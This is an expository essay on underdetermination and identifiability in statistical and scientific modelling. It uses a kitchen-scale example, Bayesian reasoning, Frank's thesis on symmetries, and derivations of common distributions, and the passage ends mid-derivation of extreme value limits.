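# Underdetermination of generative models by observed pattern: why many mechanisms fit the same data, and how to find what the data constrain

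## What does it mean for data to leave a model undecided?

Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits more than one account of how it came about. It arises wherever people reason from effects to causes, as when a doctor sees a fever that several infections could produce. Philosophers of science since Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine have argued over how much it affects scientific theories in general. Statisticians, economists and biologists meet a narrower form, which can be defined exactly, when they find that a mathematical model of some process fits their measurements but other accounts fit them too.

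The pattern is the regularity that the modeller wants to reproduce, such as a curve or a distribution of heights. A generative model is a specified process, with assumptions and adjustable numbers (parameters), that yields predictions of the data. The mechanism is the real process that the model is meant to describe. If a model reproduces the pattern, a process of that sort could have produced it in the world. Usually a great many other processes could have too, and the fit alone gives no reason to prefer one of them.

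### A parcel on a doubtful scale

Suppose someone puts a parcel on a kitchen scale three times and reads 998, 1,003 and 999 grams. The scale's zero may be off, so each reading depends on two unknowns, the parcel's weight $a$ and the zero error $b$. In a simple generative model, each reading equals $a + b$ plus a normally distributed random error (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 grams.

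The likelihood of a pair of values for $a$ and $b$ is the probability that the model, with those values, gives to the readings that were in fact observed. For readings $y_1, y_2, y_3$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ it is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_i \left(y_i - (a+b)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The two parameters enter this formula only through their sum, so raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged. The three readings are about 400 times as probable with a sum of 1,000 grams as with a sum of 1,010 grams, so even this small data set strongly constrains the sum. But a parcel of 1,000 grams on an accurate scale, a parcel of 990 grams on a scale that reads 10 grams too high, and a parcel of 1,040 grams on a scale that reads 40 grams too low all have exactly the same likelihood.

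This holds for any readings the scale might have shown, not just the three it did show. Models are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible result of a stated kind of observation, and the set of all models equivalent to a given one is its equivalence class. If we plot $a$ on one axis and $b$ on the other, each equivalence class here is a straight line. The pairs that add up to 1,000 lie on one line, and the pairs that add up to 1,010 lie on another parallel to it. Readings from the scale help us choose between lines, but not between points on the same line.

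A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the stated kind would fix it to one value. The economist Tjalling Koopmans brought the word into use. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined that the investigator already knew the full probability distribution of the observations, and asked what would remain undetermined. Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, give a general test: a function of the parameters is identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent structures, where a structure is a model with all its numbers filled in. The sum $a + b$ is identifiable because it is the same everywhere on the line, but the weight of the parcel is not identifiable.

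Outside knowledge can still favour one point on the line over another. Bayesian statisticians express such knowledge as a prior, the probability of each parameter value before seeing the data. They combine it with the likelihood to get a posterior, the probability after seeing the data. Two pairs with the same sum have the same likelihood, so updating on the data multiplies their prior probabilities by the same factor and leaves the odds between them unchanged.

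The manual for Stan, a program for fitting statistical models, demonstrates this numerically. Its *Collinearity of predictors in regressions* sets up the same kind of sum, with 100 simulated measurements from a bell curve centred on zero, and its *Problematic Posteriors* gives the results of fitting it. With no prior preference among values, the program's 90 per cent range for the sum ran from about −0.01 to 0.33, while its range for one of the two parts ran from about −2,300 to 6,000. The model sets no limit on the separate parts, so the second range reflects only how far the program's search had moved by the time it stopped. When the Stan developers added a prior under which each part probably lay within 20 of zero, the range for the single part shrank to between −12 and 12, and the range for the sum stayed the same. A reader who saw only the narrower range might mistake it for a measurement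 of the part, though its limits come mostly from the prior.

### Why such a change counts as a symmetry

A square card lies on a table with a pencil mark in one corner. If you turn it ninety degrees about its centre, its outline covers the same patch of table as before, and only the pencil mark shows that the card has moved. If you turn it forty-five degrees instead, the corners stick out where the sides used to be. Mathematicians call the ninety-degree turn a symmetry of the square because it moves the card but leaves the outline unchanged.

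Shifting 10 grams from the parcel to the zero error is a symmetry in the same sense. The predicted readings correspond to the outline, and the values of $a$ and $b$ correspond to the pencil mark, although someone who has only the readings can't see this mark. Adding 10 grams to both values is like the forty-five-degree turn, because it changes the predictions by 20 grams and we could detect that from the readings. An invariance, or symmetry, of a model is any change to the model that leaves its predictions for the data unchanged.

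A model's symmetries, the parameter changes that leave its output the same, can be discrete or continuous. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a guide for modellers in systems biology, gives an example of each. The first is a signal that is the sum of two decaying terms, $e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}$, where $t$ is time and the two $\theta$s are different decay rates. Swapping the rates leaves the signal unchanged, so each class of equivalent parameter values has exactly two members, and requiring $\theta_1$ to be the larger removes the ambiguity without ruling out any signal. The second is $\theta_1 e^{\theta_2 x + \theta_3}$, where a smaller $\theta_1$ can offset any increase in $\theta_3$. A labelling rule doesn't help here because each class contains a continuous range of parameter values.

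A model's symmetries can be used to find what the data can determine. On the scale, every permitted shift leaves the sum unchanged, and the sum is also what the readings determine. Borgqvist, Browning and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this for models made of differential equations in *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries*. They showed that the combinations of parameters that ideal data would determine, at least among nearby values, correspond to the combinations that all of the model's symmetries leave unchanged.

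### Three reasons why a choice stays open

A choice between models can stay open for three different reasons, and each calls for a different response.

More data of the same kind may never separate the models. A 1,000-gram parcel on an accurate scale and a 990-gram parcel on a scale that reads 10 grams too high both give a reading of 1,000 grams, so a million more readings would not change the odds between them. Preston and colleagues call a parameter structurally identifiable if infinite, noise-free data would determine it. They regard trying to estimate a parameter that fails this test as pointless until someone revises the model or the experiment.

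More data of the same kind may be enough to settle the choice. The three readings favour a sum of 1,000 grams over a sum of 1,001 by a factor of only 1.06, but if 300 readings also averaged 1,000 grams, the factor would be about 400. A parameter is practically identifiable if finite, noisy data fix it closely enough for the purpose. A laboratory with a fixed budget may see little difference between a parameter that is structurally unidentifiable and one that would take a billion readings to settle, since it can't settle either. The distinction is still worth knowing, because spending money on more readings helps only when the problem is practical.

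The right model may also be one that nobody has thought of. So far the only suspected fault in the scale is its zero. Suppose its spring is also slightly too stiff, so that every load registers at 97 per cent of its weight. No pair of values for $a$ and $b$ describes this situation, yet the original model would fit the readings as well as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that beside two hypotheses that account for the known facts there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". More readings do not help, and neither does a mathematical search through the equivalence class, because the search covers only the candidates that somebody has put into it.

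### Equivalent for which observations, and among which models?

A claim that two models are equivalent is therefore incomplete unless it includes the kind of observation and the set of models being considered.

Whether two models are equivalent depends partly on the kind of observation. With the parcel off, the accurate scale should show about 0 and the faulty one about 10, so a few empty readings separate two models that no number of loaded readings could. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that the same is true of scientific theories generally. New instruments and methods change what people can observe, so a judgment that two theories are equivalent is relative to the state of science at the time.

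Whether a quantity is identifiable depends just as much on the space of models. With the empty reading, the weight of the parcel is identifiable if the model allows no fault except a wrong zero. If the model also allows the stiff spring, with its unknown stiffness, the weight is no longer identifiable, even though the readings are the same. A wider space of models gives larger classes, so an investigator can shrink the classes by assuming a narrower space, without any new data.

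Koopmans's own example shows how assumptions can identify a relation that the data alone leave undecided. The price of a crop and the quantity sold both depend on two relations, demand and supply, and each relation shifts at random from one period to the next. An economist who records only prices and quantities cannot recover either relation, because any weighted mixture of the two equations has the same form and fits the records just as well. Now suppose the economist also records rainfall, and assumes that it affects supply but has no direct effect on demand. A mixture would then contain rainfall, which the model excludes from the demand equation, so the demand equation becomes identifiable, provided that rain really does affect supply. The supply equation is still not identifiable. It becomes identifiable, without any new data, if the economist also assumes that the random shifts in demand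 and supply are independent of each other. Koopmans acknowledged that every such conclusion is conditional on the validity of the model.

Basse and Bojinov (2020) turned this dependence into a definition in *A general theory of identification*. Their definition requires a set of possibilities, a statement of what an observer would see under each, and a quantity of interest. The quantity is identifiable from a given observation if it has the same value under every possibility that would have produced that observation. Lewbel (2018) pointed out in *The Identification Zoo* that even a randomized trial needs assumptions, for instance that subjects do not influence one another and that dropouts do not distort the sample.

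### Frank's thesis

Economists and statisticians developed these ideas mostly to find out whether they could estimate a particular number. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank used a related idea to criticize how scientists explain things. In *Generative models versus underlying symmetries to explain biological pattern* (2014), he started from an experiment in which the fitness of bacteria rose ever more slowly along a simple curve. He objected to the usual next step, which is to build a detailed model that reproduces the curve and count the match as progress towards the mechanism.

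He argues that the commoner a pattern is, "the greater the number of underlying generative models" which can produce it. If so, a match is weakest as evidence for a model when the pattern is one that scientists meet most often and most want to explain. He also argues that the symmetries that define the class of matching models are "the only aspects of information truly revealed by observed pattern". On the scale, that would mean that the readings reveal the sum but nothing about how it is divided between parcel and zero.

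Frank explains symmetry with the rotated square, but he also uses the word for "the group of alternative models that produce the same pattern", which is the equivalence class. It is safer to use "symmetry" for a change that leaves the pattern the same, and "equivalence class" for the set of models that such changes connect.

Both parts of the claim are less simple than the scale makes them look. "The greater the number" needs some measure of how varied the matching processes are other than a simple count, because infinitely many pairs add up to 1,000 and infinitely many add up to 1,010. A pattern can also be common without many processes leading to it. Planetary orbits are all close to ellipses, and one force accounts for them.

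The claim about symmetries is nearly true by definition if "pattern" means the complete data, because equivalent models give every possible data set the same probability. But Frank's pattern is a smooth curve that summarizes the data. Two models can share the curve and still differ in how individual measurements scatter around it, in which case the measurements contain information that the curve leaves out. Frank allows that details may matter for this scatter, and he admits that he has no solution to the problem of discovering the symmetries. Later sections test both parts of the thesis, starting with how much evidence a good fit provides.

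## How much does a good fit tell you about the process?

A model's match to a pattern is evidence for the model only to the extent that rival models would have failed to match it. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new data, and it lets us test Frank's claim that a match to a common pattern reveals little about the pattern's cause.

### Weighing a match with Bayes' rule

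Call the model $M$ and the pattern $D$. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of the model as

$$P(M\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid M)\,P(M)}{P(D\mid M)\,P(M)+P(D\mid \text{not }M)\,\left(1-P(M)\right)},$$

where $P(M)$ is the prior, $P(D\mid M)$ is the probability of the pattern if the model is right, and $P(D\mid \text{not }M)$ is its probability if one of the rivals is right.

Suppose the model has a prior of 0.1 and predicts the pattern with certainty, and that each rival either predicts the pattern with certainty or rules it out. Then $P(D\mid \text{not }M)$ is the share of the rivals' total probability held by those that predict the pattern. If that share is 2 per cent, the posterior is $0.1/(0.1+0.9\times 0.02)$, or about 0.85. If it is 60 per cent, the posterior is about 0.16, and if every rival predicts the pattern, it stays at 0.1. The model fits equally well in all three cases, so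 a modeller who studies only the model and its fit can't tell which case applies.

A good fit tells you less about the process when rival models that also fit hold a larger share of the probability, however many rivals there are. A hundred far-fetched rivals that hold 1 per cent of the probability between them hardly weaken the evidence from a good fit, but one ordinary rival that holds half of it weakens that evidence a great deal. Frank's "greater number" of matching models is workable only if it means a greater share of the probability. In practice the share is partly guesswork, because the rivals include models that nobody has thought of.

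For a comparison between $M$ and a single rival $R$, the rule takes a simpler form:

$$\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(R\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid M)}{P(D\mid R)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(R)}.$$

If both give the pattern the same probability, the first fraction on the right equals 1 and the odds don't change. In the 60 per cent case, the model's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.16, and the combined probability of the matching rivals rises from 0.54 to 0.84. Both rise by the same factor, and the probability they gain comes from the models that failed to match.

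### Are common patterns less informative?

For a model that predicts the pattern with certainty, Bayes' rule reduces to $P(M\mid D)=P(M)/P(D)$, where $P(D)$ is the pattern's overall probability across all possible processes. If the priors reflect how often each process occurs in cases of this kind, $P(D)$ is also how often the pattern turns up. Frank is right to the extent that a more common pattern raises the model's probability less. A pattern that turns up in 12 per cent of cases makes the model about 8.5 times as probable as before, and one that turns up in 64 per cent makes it only about 1.6 times as probable.

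But the comparison holds the prior fixed, and a pattern may be common because the process behind it is common. Suppose the model's prior is 0.63 and its rivals add only one percentage point to the pattern's frequency. The pattern still turns up in 64 per cent of cases, but the posterior is now 0.98 instead of 0.16. The planets' elliptical orbits are an example, because the rivals to gravity that would produce them together have very little probability.

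The frequency also has to come from comparable cases. Bell curves are common among measurements of height, but you can't infer from that how often they occur among insurance losses.

Frank (2009) put the point more carefully in an earlier paper, *The Common Patterns of Nature*. He wrote that if only one very particular process can generate a pattern, the pattern strongly suggests that process, but if many processes converge on it, a match only narrows the candidates to those that do. One of his examples is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events scattered at random, such as the number of seedlings in each square of a grid. Investigators commonly take a match with this distribution as a sign that the underlying process is random. Frank objected that they first need to know how often non-random processes combine to give the same pattern, which is $P(D\mid \text{not }M)$ in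 the notation above.

At one point in the 2014 paper, Frank went further and concluded that a detailed biochemical explanation of a bell curve "would almost certainly be wrong", because bell curves tend to appear whenever many small influences add up. The match between the explanation and the curve can't show that the explanation is wrong, since data never lower the probability of a model that predicted them with certainty. If the explanation is improbable, it was already improbable before anyone saw the curve, because it was one of a great many possible detailed explanations, and the match didn't favor it over the others.

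### Beliefs about a quantity that the data do not identify

The kitchen scale's readings usually change beliefs about the parcel, but only up to a limit, even though the readings depend only on the sum of $a$ and $b$.

Say that the parcel's label gives its weight as 1,000 grams. Let $a$ now be the amount by which its true weight exceeds the label and $b$ the zero error, both in units of 10 grams, and give each an independent standard normal prior, a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 1. We can write $a$ as half the sum plus half the difference:

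$$a=\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)+\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b).$$

Under these priors the sum and the difference are independent, and each has a variance of 2. The readings carry information about the sum alone, so after $n$ readings with noise variance $\sigma^2$ the variance of $a$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(a\mid \text{data})=\frac{1}{4}\left[\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}+2\right].$$

With no readings, the variance is 1. The random error of 5 grams gives $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ in these units, so three readings reduce the variance to 0.52. Further readings bring it closer to $1/2$ but never below, because the term for the difference does not shrink.

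If the readings settle at 1,030 grams, the posterior for the parcel's weight centres on 1,015 grams with a standard deviation of about 7, and the scale's estimated error is the other 15 grams. The split is even because the priors treat both errors as equally likely to be large. If the owner had just calibrated the scale, and so gave $b$ a standard deviation of only 1 gram, the same readings would put the parcel at almost 1,030 grams, give or take 1.

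Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, wrote that a Bayesian can always analyse a non-identified model by putting a proper prior (one whose total probability is 1) on all the parameters. But there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the posterior for some quantities is identical to the prior. Here the difference $a-b$ is one of them, and its distribution stays a bell curve with a variance of 2 however long the weighing goes on. The posterior for $a$ does change, so someone who compared prior and posterior for $a$ alone could easily conclude, wrongly, that the readings identify it. Poirier also warned that improper priors, which spread belief evenly over an infinite range, can yield posteriors that are not probability distributions. This caused the enormous range in the Stan example.

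However, *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can sometimes make a parameter identified in the Bayesian sense even though the likelihood alone does not identify it. Weighing the parcel on many scales is a simple case. Each scale has its own zero error, so a heavier parcel with lower zero errors would fit the readings equally well, and the likelihood never fixes the weight. But if we assume that the zero errors are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, they average out over many scales. With enough readings on each of 100 scales, the standard deviation for the parcel's weight falls to about 1 gram, compared with 7 grams on a single scale.

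The gain depends on the assumption that the errors centre on zero. If the factory's scales read 10 grams too high on average, the posterior will settle about 10 grams too high, still with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and adding more scales will only narrow the posterior around the wrong value. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024) analyses this danger for research communities. Identifying assumptions help researchers reach a consensus, because under them the evidence alone determines the long-run answer. But researchers who adopt such assumptions for convenience, and later take them too seriously, may end up strongly holding wrong beliefs. The paper calls this "incredible certitude", a term from the economist Charles Manski.

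### A dispute over good fits in psychology

The experimental psychologists Roberts and Pashler made a less formal argument in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000). They criticized the practice of supporting a theory by showing that it fits the data once its free parameters have been adjusted. They argued that a good fit alone doesn't show how flexible the theory is, how firmly the data rule out what it can't fit, or whether it would have fitted any other plausible result just as well.

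Suppose a theory of forgetting allows any level of recall between 20 and 80 per cent after a week. An experiment finds 50 per cent, but nobody had expected a figure outside the range from 30 to 70, so none of the expected results would have contradicted the theory. Some of them would have contradicted a theory that allowed only 45 to 55 per cent, if the measurement was accurate to within a few points. With a margin of error of 25 points, a result of 50 per cent would hardly count against a theory that required 30.

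Roberts and Pashler recommended working out which outcomes a theory rules out, then checking whether any of those outcomes were plausible. They also said that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress.

Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe stated their position in the title of their 2002 reply, *Theory Development Should Begin (But Not End) With Good Empirical Fits*. In a rejoinder the same year, Roberts and Pashler insisted that a fit is meaningful only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit. The Bayesian calculation is compatible with both views. Checking fit is a useful first filter because theories that fail can be dropped, which raises the probability of those that remain. But this filter does not test a theory that could have fitted any plausible result.

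Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, later developed the idea of a test that a theory might plausibly have failed. The prior predictive is the set of probabilities that a theory gives to the possible results before anyone has tuned it to the data, and the data prior describes which results are plausible in the first place. In Science 2.0's *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, Roberts wrote that the practice the 2000 paper criticized was continuing.

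Even a strong test may leave the mechanism open, since a rival may take the same risk and pass as well. Rodgers and Rowe's own field offers an example. With M. Buster they published a model in 1998 in which sexual activity spreads among adolescents by social contagion. In the simplest model of this sort, the share $p$ of an age group that has begun grows at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=c\,p\,(1-p),$$

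because those who have begun influence those who have not, with a strength $c$. This gives an S-shaped curve. Now suppose that there is no contagion, and that each person who has not yet begun does so at a rate $h(t)$ that depends only on age. The share then grows at the rate $h(t)(1-p)$. If $h(t)$ happens to rise with age exactly as $c\,p$ does in the contagion model, the two curves are identical.

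*Comment on "Social contagion, adolescent sexual behavior, and pregnancy"* noted that modellers can rewrite the published model in terms of a hazard rate, which is what $h(t)$ is. It also criticized the model for relying on aggregate data and for being unable to include predictors of both contagion and individual differences. A narrow S-shaped prediction could pass a demanding test against the population's curve, but that would not show that anyone had influenced anyone else.

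### Flexibility, simplicity and the prior

Bayesian statistics has a built-in way of charging a model for its flexibility. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the data when we average over its parameters $\theta$, weighted by their prior:

$$P(D\mid M)=\int P(D\mid \theta,M)\,P(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta.$$

A model's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to 1. A flexible model spreads that probability over many data sets, so it assigns less to the one that occurs.

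Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. A model in which the coin is fair gives this result a probability of 0.205. A second model allows any bias, with all values equally probable beforehand. Its best-fitting value, a 60 per cent chance of heads, gives the result a probability of 0.251, so the second model fits slightly better. But averaged over all possible biases, it gives each count of heads from 0 to 10 a probability of $1/11$, or 0.091, so the marginal likelihood favours the fair coin by a factor of about 2.3. Nine heads would have favoured the second model by a factor of about 9, so a flexible model can overcome the penalty for its flexibility when it needs that flexibility to fit the data.

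This helps when the competing models differ in what they can fit. In the contagion example, when the data follow the contagion model's S-shaped curve, a hazard rate that can take any shape would usually be penalized relative to that model. The penalty disappears if the hazard rate is restricted to the same family of curves, with the same priors on its parameters.

The scale example shows why the method fails for equivalent models. In one model, the scale is accurate and the parcel's weight differs from its label by an unknown amount. In the other, the label is right and the scale has an unknown zero error. If both unknowns have the same standard normal prior, the models give every possible set of readings the same marginal likelihood. Preferring models with fewer parameters, for example by giving them a higher prior, can't separate the two either, because each has one parameter.

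We could break the tie by assuming that zero errors are typically smaller, with a standard deviation of 5 grams instead of 10. If three readings average 1,020 grams, the marginal likelihoods then favour the model with the odd parcel by a factor of about 35. This preference arises only because we changed the prior for $b$. The change is justified if we know from other evidence that kitchen scales are that accurate. If we chose the narrower prior for convenience, we would get the same factor but learn nothing about the parcel.

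Such ties occur in working science. In a recognition test, a person decides whether each word was on an earlier list. Signal-detection models assume that each word produces some strength of memory and that the person answers "old" if the strength exceeds a threshold. In the standard version, the strengths follow bell curves. Wixted and Mickes (2010), in *Useful scientific theories are useful*, noted that a version with lognormal strengths, which have a long tail to the right, fits the data exactly as well. Suppose, for example, that strengths centre on 0 for new words and 1 for old words, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is 0.5. The person then correctly recognizes 69 per cent of old words and wrongly accepts 31 per cent of new ones. Replacing every strength $x$ by $e^x$ and the threshold by $e^{0.5}$ makes the distributions lognormal, but both percentages stay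 the same because the same words exceed the threshold.

The responses alone give no reason to choose between the two versions, which have the same number of parameters. A psychologist may find the bell curves more natural, but philosophers disagree about whether such theoretical virtues are a guide to truth.

### When does a successful forecast add evidence?

Scientists often trust a forecast more than a fit, since nobody can have tuned the model to results that did not yet exist. Bayes' rule treats a forecast $D_2$, made after seeing data $D_1$, as a further update:

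$$\frac{P(M\mid D_1,D_2)}{P(R\mid D_1,D_2)}=\frac{P(D_2\mid D_1,M)}{P(D_2\mid D_1,R)}\times\frac{P(M\mid D_1)}{P(R\mid D_1)}.$$

The rivals that matter now are those that survived the first data. Suppose the model whose probability rose only from 0.1 to 0.16 correctly forecasts a new result. If rivals that made the same forecast account for 2 per cent of the surviving rivals' total probability, the model's probability rises to 0.90. If they account for a quarter, it rises to 0.43, and if every surviving rival made the same forecast, it stays at 0.16. A bold and accurate forecast is therefore uninformative about the mechanism if every surviving rival made it too.

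An old result that nobody used in building or tuning the model can count for as much as a new one, because the formula does not include the result's date. Forecasting mainly protects against hidden tuning, where a modeller tries many versions and reports the one that worked. It is also a good test of whether a curve continues as expected, as with a forecast of later bacterial fitness, but a successful forecast does not distinguish between processes that imply the same curve.

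Observationally equivalent models with the same prior over whatever the data can determine give every future observation of the stated kind the same probability, so successful forecasts of that kind cannot distinguish them. A forecast of a different kind of observation may do so. For example, the contagion model and the age-dependent rate forecast the same curve for next year's adolescents if nothing else changes. But if a teenager moves to a school where hardly anyone has begun, the contagion model forecasts a delay and the age-dependent rate does not.

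## Why do so many processes produce the same few distributions?

Many measured patterns are sums, products or extremes of many smaller effects, and combining the effects removes most of the detail about each one. Very different processes can therefore approach the same distribution as the number of effects grows. Mathematicians call this the limiting distribution, and they call the set of processes that approach it its domain of attraction. Frank's claim that common patterns have a "greater number" of matching models makes most sense as a claim about these domains.

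### What remains when many effects add up

Suppose the time for each stage of a repair job is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. Short times are the most probable, and the probability falls by the same factor with every further hour, so the times for a job with only one stage are very lopsided. But if the job has 100 stages, the total time approximately follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with a mean of 100 hours and a standard deviation of 10 hours.

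By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions approaches a Gaussian whatever their individual distributions, as long as their variances are finite and no single contribution dominates.

The reason is easiest to see from a distribution's cumulants, a series of numbers that describe its position and shape. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third reflects lopsidedness and the fourth reflects the weight of the tails. In a Gaussian, every cumulant after the second is zero. When independent quantities add up, so do their cumulants, so if each contribution has a $k$-th cumulant of $\kappa_k$, the sum has $n\kappa_k$. To compare shapes, we measure the sum in units of its own standard deviation, $\sqrt{n\kappa_2}$, and the $k$-th cumulant becomes

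$$\frac{n\kappa_k}{(n\kappa_2)^{k/2}}=\frac{\kappa_k}{\kappa_2^{k/2}}\;n^{1-k/2}.$$

The third cumulant shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the fourth as $1/n$, and later ones faster still. Only the mean and the variance remain, and they determine the bell curve's center and width.

How quickly does the detail become undetectable? The third cumulant in these units is the skewness. An exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, so the sum of $n$ exponential times has a skewness of $2/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.2 for 100 stages. In a sample of $N$ values from a true Gaussian, the measured skewness scatters around zero with a standard error of about $\sqrt{6/N}$. The real skewness equals two standard errors when

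$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}=2\sqrt{\frac{6}{N}},\qquad\text{that is, when } N=6n.$$

An investigator would need records of about 600 jobs to tell 100 exponential stages from a Gaussian by skewness, and about 60,000 if each job had 10,000 stages. Even with that many records, the measured skewness would reach two standard errors only about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

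Symmetrical contributions are much harder to detect. If each stage were equally likely to take any time between zero and two hours, the total would have no skewness, and the investigator would have to rely on the fourth cumulant. By the same calculation, this would require about $67n^2$ jobs, or roughly 670,000 for 100 stages.

For any finite number of stages, these models are not quite observationally equivalent, so enough data of the same kind would separate them. But the sample size needed grows with the number of contributions until it exceeds what anyone could realistically collect.

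The mean and variance carry some information about the stages, but how much depends on what the investigator assumes. If the stages are exponential, a mean of 100 hours and a standard deviation of 10 hours imply that there are 100 of them. But 25 stages, each with a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 2 hours, would give the same bell curve.

The repair stages are independent and identical, but the theorem does not require this. In the 2009 paper, Frank described versions that allow contributions with different distributions and some sequences in which each term depends on earlier ones. Each version covers part of the Gaussian's domain of attraction, and nobody has a complete list of the processes in it. When effects multiply, their logarithms add, so the logarithm of the product approaches a Gaussian and the product approaches a lognormal distribution. If single contributions to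 a sum can be so large that their variance is infinite, the sum may approach a distribution with power-law tails instead of a Gaussian.

### Deriving the same distributions from invariances

One can also derive the exponential and the Gaussian without adding anything up, by asking which transformations leave the pattern unchanged. Frank (2016), in *Common probability patterns arise from simple invariances*, argued that this is the more fundamental explanation.

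Take the time until a radioactive atom decays. An atom that has already lasted an hour is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one, so the curve of remaining times has the same shape whenever the observer starts the clock. If $f(x)$ is the probability density, a shift by any amount $a$ can change only its height:

$$f(x+a)=\alpha(a)\,f(x).$$

Differentiating with respect to $a$ and setting $a=0$ gives $f'(x)=-\lambda f(x)$, where $-\lambda$ stands for $\alpha'(0)$. Every solution is a multiple of $e^{-\lambda x}$. Since the total probability must be 1, $f$ is the exponential density, $\lambda e^{-\lambda x}$ for positive $x$.

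For the Gaussian, imagine a player throwing darts at a point. Suppose that the horizontal error $x$ and the vertical error $y$ are independent, and that the cloud of holes looks the same after any turn of the board. Independence means that the density at a point is a product, $f(x)f(y)$. Invariance to rotation means that it depends only on the squared distance from the centre, $x^2+y^2$. If we write $h(x^2)$ for $f(x)/f(0)$, the two conditions together require

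$$h(x^2)\,h(y^2)=h(x^2+y^2).$$

Adding $y^2$ to the squared distance therefore multiplies $h$ by a factor that does not depend on $x$. This is the shift rule again, so $h$ must be an exponential function of squared distance. Hence $f(x)$ is a Gaussian, proportional to $e^{-cx^2}$ for some positive $c$.

Neither condition is enough alone. Darts spread evenly over a disc look the same after any turn, but their horizontal and vertical errors are not independent, because a dart with a very large horizontal error must have a small vertical one. If the errors are independent and each is spread evenly between the same two limits, the darts fill a square, which looks the same only after quarter turns. Frank's derivation starts from an exponential distribution of squared distance and spreads it evenly around the circle, so it does not need to assume independence separately.

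These derivations don't depend on the details of the player's arm or the forces inside the atom, so any mechanism that satisfies the conditions will give the same curve. But something must still bring about those conditions. Frank acknowledged assuming the invariances in the 2016 paper and said that justifying them remains an open problem. Inferring the invariance from the curve is also risky. Someone who measures only the horizontal errors and finds a bell curve can't conclude that the cloud is round, because the vertical errors might be twice as large.

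### Maximum entropy

Before 2016, Frank relied mainly on maximum entropy, a method that the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads probability over the possible values:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

The method is to find the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that satisfy some stated constraints, such as a fixed average.

A small example shows why this might predict anything. Suppose twelve households own twelve cars between them, and none has more than two. Only one arrangement gives every household one car, while 924 arrangements give six households no car and six households two. The split with the most arrangements, 34,650, has four households with no car, four with one and four with two. It also has the highest entropy. If every arrangement is equally probable, we should expect a split close to this one. With more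 households, such splits make up an ever larger share of the arrangements.

Now let $y$ be a positive quantity with a known mean $\mu$. To maximize entropy while keeping the total probability at 1 and the mean at $\mu$, we use two Lagrange multipliers, $\psi$ and $\lambda$, and set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

$$-\log p(y)-1-\psi-\lambda y=0.$$

This gives $p(y)\propto e^{-\lambda y}$, the exponential distribution, with $\lambda=1/\mu$. If the constraint fixes the average of another function $g(y)$, the same steps give $p(y)\propto e^{-\lambda g(y)}$. Fixing the average squared deviation from the mean therefore gives a Gaussian, and fixing the average logarithm gives $e^{-\lambda\log y}=y^{-\lambda}$, a power law. Frank (2009) derived the common distributions this way.

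| Constraint | Distribution with the highest entropy | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper limits only | Uniform | Throws of a fair die |
| Mean of a positive quantity | Exponential | Energy among particles |
| Mean and variance | Gaussian | Errors of measurement |
| Mean logarithm, above a lower limit | Power law | Large fortunes |
| Mean and mean logarithm of a positive quantity | Gamma | Age at onset of cancer |
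| Mean count over many tiny intervals, each with one event at most | Poisson | Seedlings in the squares of a grid |

The central limit theorem fits this scheme. As we add independent contributions and rescale the total to keep its variance constant, its entropy rises towards the maximum for that variance, which is the entropy of a Gaussian.

If a cancer begins only after $k$ separate events, and the wait for each is exponential with the same mean, its age of onset follows the gamma distribution in the table exactly, as the total time of the repair job does. But any process that fixes the mean and the mean logarithm, and randomizes everything else, leads to the same curve, so a match with it is weaker evidence for a sequence of events than it might seem. Frank (2014), in *How to read probability distributions as statements about process*, agreed that cancer depends on multiple events, but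 pointed out that other parts of cancer biology support this.

### The largest of many draws

Some outcomes depend on the largest of many values instead of their sum. A flood defence, for example, has to withstand the highest water of the century. Extreme value theory describes the distribution of such maxima.

Let $\hat F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw exceeds $y$. The largest of $n$ independent draws, $M_n$, is below $y$ only if every draw is, so

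$$P(M_n<y)=\left[1-\hat F(y)\right]^n.$$

Suppose that the upper tail follows a power law, $\hat F(y)=y^{-1/a}$ for $y$ above 1. Multiplying $y$ by $n^a$ then divides the tail probability by exactly $n$, and we get

$$P(M_n<n^a y)=\left[1-\frac{y^{-1/a}}{n}\right]^n\longrightarrow e^{-y^{-1/a}}.$$

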